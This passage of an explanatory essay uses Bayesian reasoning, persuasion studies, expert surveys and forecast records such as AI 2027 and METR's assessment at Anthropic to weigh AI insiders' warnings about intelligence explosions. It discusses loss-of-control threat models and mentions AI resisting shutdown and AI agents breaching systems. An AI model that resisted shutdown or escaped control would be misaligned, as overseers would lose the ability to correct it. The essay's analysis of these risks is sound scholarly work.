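|---|---|---|
| Speaker is reliable | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0080 | 0 |
| Speaker is unreliable | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0198 |

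The four numbers add up to 0.0280. The top row makes up 29% of that total, so the listener's trust in the speaker falls from 80% to 29%. The left column also makes up 29%, so the listener's belief in the claim about superintelligence rises from 1% to 29%.

Trust falls here because the listener thought the claim had a 1% chance of being true, but that an unreliable speaker had a 10% chance of making it. A listener who initially gave superintelligence a 20% chance would trust the speaker more afterwards, at 89%, and would think the claim 91% likely to be true. Two people who trust a speaker equally can therefore hear the same claim and come to disagree about the speaker's reliability, without either having reasoned badly.

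The loss of trust also makes the speaker's later claims less believable. If the first listener hears the same person make a second, unrelated claim with a prior of 1%, belief in it rises only to about 5%. Anyone who needs to be believed again therefore has a reason to tone down an extreme opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). If he is right, their public statements understate what they expect.

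Collins and colleagues tested whether a speaker's claims change how reliable people think the speaker is, using everyday subjects rather than AI. They asked 131 people, mostly recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, to rate a person's reliability from 0 to 10, then to rate it again after reading something the person had said. In one example, a nurse recommends either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. When they repeated the experiment online with 79 people, expected claims had about the same effect, but unexpected ones lowered the ratings by only 0.2, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that unexpected claims make a speaker seem less reliable is therefore weaker than the evidence that expected claims make a speaker seem more reliable.

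In a companion experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source, such as a nurse, raised the rating by about 1.8 points, while an unreliable one, such as a drug addict, lowered it by about 0.7. The fall was larger when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source can at worst provide no information, but these participants took its word as evidence for the opposite.

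Someone who distrusts AI companies might think superintelligence is less likely because the companies predict it. That would make sense only if companies were *more* likely to predict superintelligence when it wasn't coming than when it was. If a company would predict it in either case, the prediction shouldn't change what listeners believe.

### Evidence that arrives through a speaker

AI companies often present test results as well as opinions, but listeners usually have to trust the company about both. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, studied how the strength of evidence and the reliability of its source together affect how convincing an argument is. They asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convinced someone should be by arguments such as "this drug is safe, because no experiment has found side effects". The speaker mentioned either one experiment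 or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Fifty experiments were more convincing than one, and the number made more difference when the report came from *Science*.

Hahn and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule. If a listener doubts the speaker, that doubt limits how far any evidence the speaker describes can change the listener's belief. In the example with 80% trust, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.02 = 41, and it stays at 41 or below even if the speaker claims to have seen overwhelming proof.

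There is a limit to how much Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its research and development can change belief, because the company made the measurement itself. Outside checks can raise that limit, but only if listeners trust the checker. According to Linford (2026), in *Scientists and Insiders Counter the AI Doom Warnings*, Anthropic chose a unit of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded safety evaluator, in a five-year arrangement worth $1 billion. Observers had expected a non-profit such as METR. Listeners have to judge how readily an evaluator would publish unwelcome results about such a large business partner.

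### When many speakers agree

A second speaker can restore trust in the first. If someone equally trusted and entirely independent also predicts superintelligence, the first listener's belief rises from 29% to 94%, and trust in each speaker rises to 92%. This happens because two unreliable speakers would both make this claim by chance only 1% of the time.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss cases where agreement between independent witnesses makes an unlikely report more credible than a likely one. For example, two witnesses might pick the same person out of a police line-up. Each has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks at random. With three people in the line-up, the chance that they picked the right one is 89%. With a hundred people it is 99%, although each person was much less likely to be guilty to begin with. This is because unreliable witnesses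 are much less likely to agree by accident when there are more people to choose from.

This reasoning applies only to speakers who reach their conclusions independently, and AI researchers don't. They read the same papers, change jobs between the same few companies (Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic), and talk to one another. A thousand researchers who independently reached the same astonishing conclusion would be nearly impossible to doubt, but a second speaker who only repeats the first leaves the listener's belief at 29%.

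More than 1,000 research staff at the leading AI companies signed an employees' letter in July 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. The signatories want the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatures show that concern extends well beyond a few eccentrics, but they are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements would be. The strength of the consensus also depends on how many people could have signed but didn't.

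The employees who signed the letter asked a government for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, which is the subject of the mechanism claim. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they thought the mechanism was a fantasy. But a researcher could sign while giving superintelligence a low probability, because tools for slowing down are useful even against an unlikely danger. The letter is therefore better evidence of their views on the mechanism than of their views on the end state.

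Published interviews can make agreement look stronger than it is. Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

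### Speaking against one's own interest

In principle, an admission should be more convincing than a boast, because the speaker stands to lose by making it. A company that would lose money by admitting a fault will rarely admit one it doesn't have, so the likelihood ratio is high: the admission is much more probable if the fault is real than if it isn't.

Research on how a speaker's interests affect persuasion goes back at least to a 1966 study by Elaine Walster and colleagues. *The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research and reports that people who argue for their own interests are usually less persuasive than people who have nothing at stake or who argue against their interests. But researchers have not consistently found that people who argue against their interests are more persuasive than impartial people.

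Herne and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a representative sample of 1,600 Finns and a further 225 students. Each participant read two political arguments and rated, from 0 to 10, how good each would seem to people in general. Only the speaker varied. For example, an argument for building more wind turbines came from the head of a company that builds them, a childless middle-aged person, or someone who lives near a noisy wind farm.

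Arguments from impartial speakers scored about half a point higher than the same arguments from people speaking against their interests. Impartial speakers had a clear advantage over self-interested ones on only one of the six arguments. Participants also tended to find people who spoke against their interests low in credibility. Herne and colleagues suggest that such speakers seemed irrational and that participants suspected them of having hidden reasons.

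The result has some weaknesses. The impartial and reluctant speakers sometimes differed in expertise as well as interest, though the analysis was designed to allow for this. For an argument about dismissing employees, only about 36% of participants remembered who the reluctant speaker was. The arguments were also about Finnish politics, where people often already have a side. Still, people often show a similar suspicion of AI companies, wondering about a company's motives when it says its product could end humanity.

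### Warnings as disguised promotion

Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, writes that people have often dismissed technology leaders' dire predictions as attempts to market their products, present themselves as the best people to be in charge, or bring about regulation that benefits the leading companies.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerations and turns its promises into threats. Others have since applied the word to the industry's own warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones's examples are Coxon and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

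When an AI company warns that superintelligence could escape human control, it claims both that AI will become immensely powerful and that nobody can make it safe. The second claim may hurt the company, but the first is what it would like investors to believe. A company speaks against its interest about how powerful AI will become only when it reports that progress has stalled. Its warnings therefore deserve some extra credit as evidence of danger, but much less as evidence that AI will become superintelligent.

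Jones also points to the industry's record of wrong predictions, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. Such failures are a reason to think that people in the industry make bold claims whether or not they are true. But Gates was making a promise, and people have different reasons for making promises than for giving warnings. Jones goes too far in writing that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve had already cut a language model's training time by 1%, which is a small piece of evidence, though far from proof of a self-sustaining loop.

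The standfirst of science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has made that idea better known, but it didn't invent the idea of an AI far beyond human control. Good, Vinge and Chalmers, who had no chatbots to sell, published their arguments between 1965 and 2010, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

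### Warnings as costly admissions

Some investors have reacted badly to AI companies' warnings, though they ought to like them if the warnings were simply good advertising. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, relaying a Business Insider article, reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed the fears as complete nonsense. Wall Street couldn't understand why Anthropic's employees would say their main product might kill people just before what could be the largest stock market flotation in history.

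Gerstner's dismissal is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because he has invested in AI companies and would have reason to dismiss the fears even if they were justified. It is better evidence about whether the warnings hurt those companies financially, since an investor who thought the warnings were raising the value of his shares would have no commercial reason to attack them.

The same article shows how one development can serve as either promotion or warning. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's largest models could now train smaller ones, which saves money. Investors heard a business opportunity, while some researchers heard a step towards AI that they couldn't control. (The article calls this recursive self-improvement, though cheaper small models needn't feed back into further gains.)

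Private conversations are another test, because people who were frightened only for show would have no reason to keep it up among colleagues. In messages that the New York Times saw, one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's public statement, "It's what we've all been saying", and another welcomed his decision to take the group chat public. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, in The Straits Times, reports these messages and also describes researchers at several companies discussing how to raise the alarm at private dinners and in encrypted chats. Reporters choose which messages to quote, but these fit badly with the idea of a marketing campaign.

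Some warnings also damage the company's claim to be the responsible one, so a company that wanted to look the safest would not choose to make them. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to have one, according to The New Republic. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit organisation, said that the industry, explicitly including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The risk he meant, Ghaffary reports, was a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities that leads to an irreversible loss of control.

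Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and companies feared that agreeing to slow down could get them into trouble under competition law. On this view, the essay was an admission that could hurt his company.

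A company gives up much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone, and a company in the lead might even benefit. Linford argues that when the leading laboratories agree on a warning that would also protect their lead, their agreement is evidence first of a shared interest and only then of danger. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Amodei's call didn't go far enough. According to Smartmania, he told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and that they could stop on their own.

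The steps a company takes alone are therefore more informative than those it proposes for everyone. A resignation such as Coxon's is also more informative than a speech, because the speaker gives up a job. But even a resignation mainly shows what the speaker believes.

### Sincere people can still be wrong

Sincerity alone does not make a warning credible, because the speaker also has to be in a position to know whether it is true. Companies may employ many sincere believers for reasons unrelated to whether their beliefs are true. For example, according to Dnes.bg, AI researchers tend to come from universities and want to do good. An offer of wealth alone might put them off, so a company tells them that the technology is dangerous enough to need their help. People who find that persuasive are more likely to take the job.

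Suppose that 60% of a company's researchers would expect superintelligence if it were coming, and that 30% would expect it even if it weren't, because the company attracts people who already believe in it. If a listener were certain that one of these researchers sincerely expected superintelligence, that evidence would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. It would raise the listener's probability that superintelligence is coming from 20% to 33%, or from 1% to 2%. Much of the public argument is about whether the warnings are a stunt, but with numbers like these, the answer would change a careful listener's belief only a little.

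Insiders still have some value as witnesses despite selection, because they see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI now does, which outsiders can only read about. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that senior employees are in general *more* concerned than junior ones. This could be because they know more, because less worried employees left earlier, or because promotion favours people who share the founders' outlook.

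Insiders don't all agree about the extinction warnings. According to Linford, anonymous employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind told the BBC that the warnings are too vague about how extinction would happen. These employees have an interest too, since their companies might suffer if the public panicked. But because they are anonymous, they gain little personally from defending their employers, and they have the same sort of inside knowledge as the colleagues they criticise.

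Their complaint is about extinction, but it resembles one that careful doubters make about superintelligence, that people have asserted an outcome without explaining the last few steps. An employee could consider the warnings about extinction vague and still expect machines to surpass people in nearly every field.

### Fearing AI while distrusting its makers

The American public seems to accept that AI could be dangerous without trusting the people who warn of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must have given both answers.

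People can distrust AI company leaders and still believe that AI is dangerous, though this would be hard if those leaders were their only source. Someone who ignores Amodei and Altman can still hear about the danger from former employees, academics, or news reports of AI agents breaking into another company's systems. Distrust of a leader is a reason to give that leader's forecasts little weight, but it has no bearing on evidence from elsewhere.

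People are also less reassured by speakers they distrust. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and expect company leaders to call it safe 90% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. Hearing them call it safe would lower that person's estimate of the danger only to about 28%.

As with the YouGov poll on extinction, neither answer measures what people think about the end state. Even a small probability is enough to cause concern when everyone's life is at risk, so a person who gives superintelligence a 5% chance could truthfully answer "very concerned". When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone in the larger group may fear AI in large part because they distrust the people who control it.

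## Why experts disagree, and how their forecasts have fared

The AI Impacts surveys asked different people about each claim, so they can't show how many researchers accept the mechanism but doubt its predicted outcome. Interviews can, because each person answers every question. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Nearly all of them thought recursive self-improvement was possible, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth.

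### What the interviews found

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching the literature on intelligence explosions and AI-assisted research, eight through workshops at two major AI conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

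Many of these people had already worked on the subject, so their answers can't represent the whole field. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but a smaller share of a random sample might well say so. The sorting of the answers is also uncertain, because Field alone devised the categories after reading the transcripts, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed with him. For the charts, he and his colleagues used the AI model Claude to classify each participant's position.

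The paper gives two different counts of the participants who rejected the idea that AI could improve itself autonomously. In one place, all but one acknowledged the possibility, while in another, two clearly dismissed it. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that "all but two of 25 AI experts" said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, which is a stronger claim than that they were comfortable discussing one.

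Only two people dismissed the mechanism, so at least 14 of the 16 doubters doubted explosive growth without dismissing it. That combination is common among specialists, at least in this sample. But the 16 include anyone who expressed a doubt, whatever they concluded, and the interviewers invited doubts by asking whether people were "skeptical of parts" of the idea. In that question, they also described the explosion as growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension", which combines a claim about speed with one about the end state. Some participants may have objected to only one of these.

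Most doubters could name the obstacles they expected. Participants cited computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. Two participants thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, but that recognising the good ones would be difficult.

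Someone who just found the conclusion absurd would find it harder to name a weak step in the argument, though a clever person can always think of a reason afterwards. A better test is whether they change their minds when that step gets stronger. In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed what they would expect to see on the way to automated research, or what would change their view. One professor would look for a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at a large technology company would look for models that could judge research ideas in a field they hadn't trained on. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they kept to their own tests.

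### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through step-by-step improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening and would stay gradual. There were only seven company researchers and nine academics, so replacing two or three of them could have noticeably changed the pattern.

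Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former company researcher attributed it partly to first-hand experience, since people inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, as well as the false predictions that it would soon stall. That experience is real evidence and a reason to be suspicious of similar arguments, but it covers only the past few years, and people may remember the failed objections better than the ones that held up.

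Company researchers also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. If so, views at companies and universities would differ even if researchers at both had the same information. The four former employees had seen the inside of a company but no longer worked there, and their views of the path were mixed. This weakly suggests that first-hand experience doesn't convince everyone, but people who lose faith in a company's plans are more likely to leave it.

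More sceptical participants pointed to money, since companies depend on investors who reward large promises. Academics face reviewers who reward criticism, and one professor described the resulting attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while people in Silicon Valley discuss the same ideas freely. A company researcher thought academics also feared losing their funding.

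Fear of ridicule can make a group look more sceptical than it is. If 40 out of 100 academics expected an intelligence explosion, but half of them kept quiet while all the doubters spoke up, only 20 of the 80 people speaking would be believers, and an outsider would put the share at 25%. Silence also keeps people from examining the arguments. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, whereas everyone interviewed at the companies said they discuss it regularly, with encouragement from their leaders. Company researchers therefore probably know the arguments better, but they hear them mostly from colleagues who share their outlook.

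Only one of these explanations, first-hand experience, gives an outsider a reason to side with the companies. Selection, money and fear of ridicule would produce much the same divide whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming.

A larger study found no comparable divide between professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has more than 300 members, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. When the institute compared the groups' forecasts in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% that chance alone would produce. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a difference between those companies' employees and everyone else. In addition, the questions were about things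 like driverless taxis and new drugs, not intelligence explosions.

Disagreement within the panel was much larger, so someone's profession would be a poor guide to their forecast. The experts were asked how likely it was that, by 2040, AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter gave it at least an 81% chance, and the least optimistic quarter gave it at most 30%.

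### What different experts know

Some AI experts know the arguments much better than others. For his earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academics. A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) or had only heard of it. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this doesn't fit, because the other 37% must have known at least a little about it.) The people least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with such concepts.

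Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but those who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. Field's survey makes it harder to separate these effects because he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme on AI safety, where people would know the vocabulary and care about the risks. A person can also understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the technical term for it.

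Respondents to the same survey also disagreed about a technical question, where vocabulary matters less. Only 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does better research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on this question, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The safety researchers aren't obviously better placed to judge this, because they were slightly less familiar with the more difficult concepts of machine learning.

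Superforecasters have a different kind of expertise, a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

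The institute later organised a more structured debate between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. If the two groups had disagreed only because they were unaware of each other's arguments, eight weeks of debate should have narrowed the gap much more. Their expectations for the years up to 2030 were fairly similar, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen later.

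Both studies asked about catastrophe, so their results don't measure either group's views on superintelligence. But they suggest what each kind of expertise is good for. A technical specialist can tell whether a chip shortage would stop a line of research or could be worked around. A superforecaster is better at starting from how often similar things have happened and at not overreacting to a vivid story. But that skill comes from questions that were settled within a year or so, and there are no past intelligence explosions to learn from. People who know the arguments well can keep separate claims apart and recognize old objections, but they may have read far more from one side than from the other.

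One question from the 2022 tournament has since been settled. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in summer 2025. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the specialists on this kind of question by almost four to one. However, this is only one question, and the result surprised both groups.

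### A sceptical panel in 2009

Experts' views also change as the evidence does. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for the field, gathered leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. They reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion but called for more research into preventing AI systems from behaving unexpectedly. Seventeen years later Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the panel, co-signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which describes a coherent path to an intelligence explosion.

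The report gave the panel's overall view, which may not have been exactly Horvitz's, and the 2026 paper calls the evidence preliminary and mixed, so it would be too simple to say that he was wrong and then changed his mind. In 2009 no AI system could do a useful share of AI research, so there was little evidence that a self-improvement loop could start. A careful person could have been sceptical then and concerned now by the same standard of evidence. The panel's scepticism is therefore a poor argument against an intelligence explosion today, and Horvitz's signature mainly shows that he now thinks the possibility is worth preparing for.

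### Forecasts that missed in both directions

AI's founders expected progress to come much faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These failures are a reason to treat AI researchers' dates with some caution, but the chess prediction was wrong only about the date. A sceptic who used its failure in 1967 to argue that computers would never beat the best players would have been more wrong than Simon and Newell were.

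In recent years, AI has usually progressed faster than experts expected. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, for example, have kept moving their dates for human-level machines closer. But experts don't always underestimate AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey in which forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, but overestimated how well the best AI would do on a test of software repair by the end of 2025. They expected a score of 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

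How well AI does also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast that AI would handle software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy and cheap to check. The factor now seems to be around 20. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, however, AI manages only about half or a third of the length it manages in METR's tests. An AI that could do ten-hour tasks in METR's tests would therefore manage tasks of about 200 hours if the results were easy to check, but only three to five hours on ordinary company tasks. Two forecasters could watch the same AI system do different tasks and each conclude that the other had been badly wrong.

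### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, takes over AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, although critics and supporters often treat the scenario as a prediction for 2027.

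The scenario made many numerical predictions that anyone could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software repair test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, although they published every prediction and outcome.

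At 65% of the predicted speed, the explosive progress that the scenario placed in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In early 2026 the group's forecasts were even later, but they have since moved closer again, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| When | What the AI Futures Project expected |
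|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
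| November 2026 | AI of that kind is likely in 2027 (all the forecasters), unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

The rows describe different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasts clearly moved away from 2027 and then back. Anyone who takes new evidence seriously has to revise their forecasts, so frequent changes don't make a forecaster unreliable. But an honest forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go, so large swings in both directions show that the earlier evidence settled little.

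The main reason for the change in November was a study of Anthropic, in which METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

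This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

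Progress is therefore no longer simply behind the scenario. Most of the quantities Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were still behind schedule in July. AI's contribution to the speed of research had also been behind, but by METR's estimate it is now ahead. These findings are compatible because AI's abilities can be lower than predicted while rising faster than predicted.

### How much the November evidence can bear

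Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

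METR thought any factor between 1.3 and 3 was possible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could understate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research.

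In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. The answers therefore don't clearly meet the test suggested by one of the 25 interviewees, who would take a tenfold gain for AI researchers as a sign that automated research had arrived. If people did 12 times as much work and progress only doubled, something other than their working speed must be limiting progress.

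The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too much on benchmarks. He used OpenAI and Google data on the real work AI does inside those companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's extended trend predicted. Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. They may also differ because benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks, as the Redwood forecaster's numbers suggest.

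Several well-known people became much more alarmed in November, but their alarm isn't independent evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community where many people know one another, and quotes a sceptic's complaint that the METR report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Lifland moved his median date for AI that can replace human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027, and he and his colleagues named the METR report as their biggest single reason. If METR has misread the data, they were wrong to change their forecasts by as much as they did.

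Other forecasters moved much less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still thinks such AI is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had already reported about themselves. One answer is that a company's claim about its own progress deserves less trust than an outsider's, even when the outsider depends on the company for access. So a forecaster can consistently change an estimate a little after Anthropic's announcement and more after METR's.

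### What a correct forecast for 2027 would show

Events will soon test some of these predictions. Anthropic has forecast AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a checkable prediction and argues that it probably won't come true. Within about a year, we'll also know whether AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. The results should change how much people trust each forecaster's predictions about the next few years.

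They will provide less information about the end-state claim. The table uses invented numbers for someone who reads that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at a leading company.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of such a report | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardly speeds up AI research | 40% | 5% | 9% |
| AI speeds it up, but progress levels off before superintelligence | 40% | 30% | 55% |
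| AI speeds it up, and progress reaches superintelligence | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The reader's belief that AI speeds up AI research rises from 60% to 91%. Their belief in superintelligence rises from 20% to 36%, but nearly two thirds of that rise comes from their greater confidence that AI speeds up research. Assuming AI does speed up research, the probability they give to superintelligence rises only from 33% to 40%. The report is weak evidence about whether faster research leads to superintelligence, because they would expect fast progress in 2026 either way.

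A failed forecast would have a similarly limited effect. Suppose someone gives the end-state claim a 50% chance. They think AI has a 50% chance of replacing human AI researchers by the end of 2027 if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. If that happens, their confidence in the claim should rise to 63%, and if it doesn't, their confidence should fall to 42%. These changes are worth making, but neither would settle the question. But if someone predicts superintelligence *by a certain year* and it hasn't arrived by then, their prediction is wrong.

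Forecasts that do reach superintelligence depend on an extra assumption. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicts it in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Careful doubters dispute that condition, and a year of doubled progress doesn't establish it. The group's most ambitious milestone for 2027 is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every task, which its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even that AI might be only slightly better than the experts, and so still short of superintelligence.
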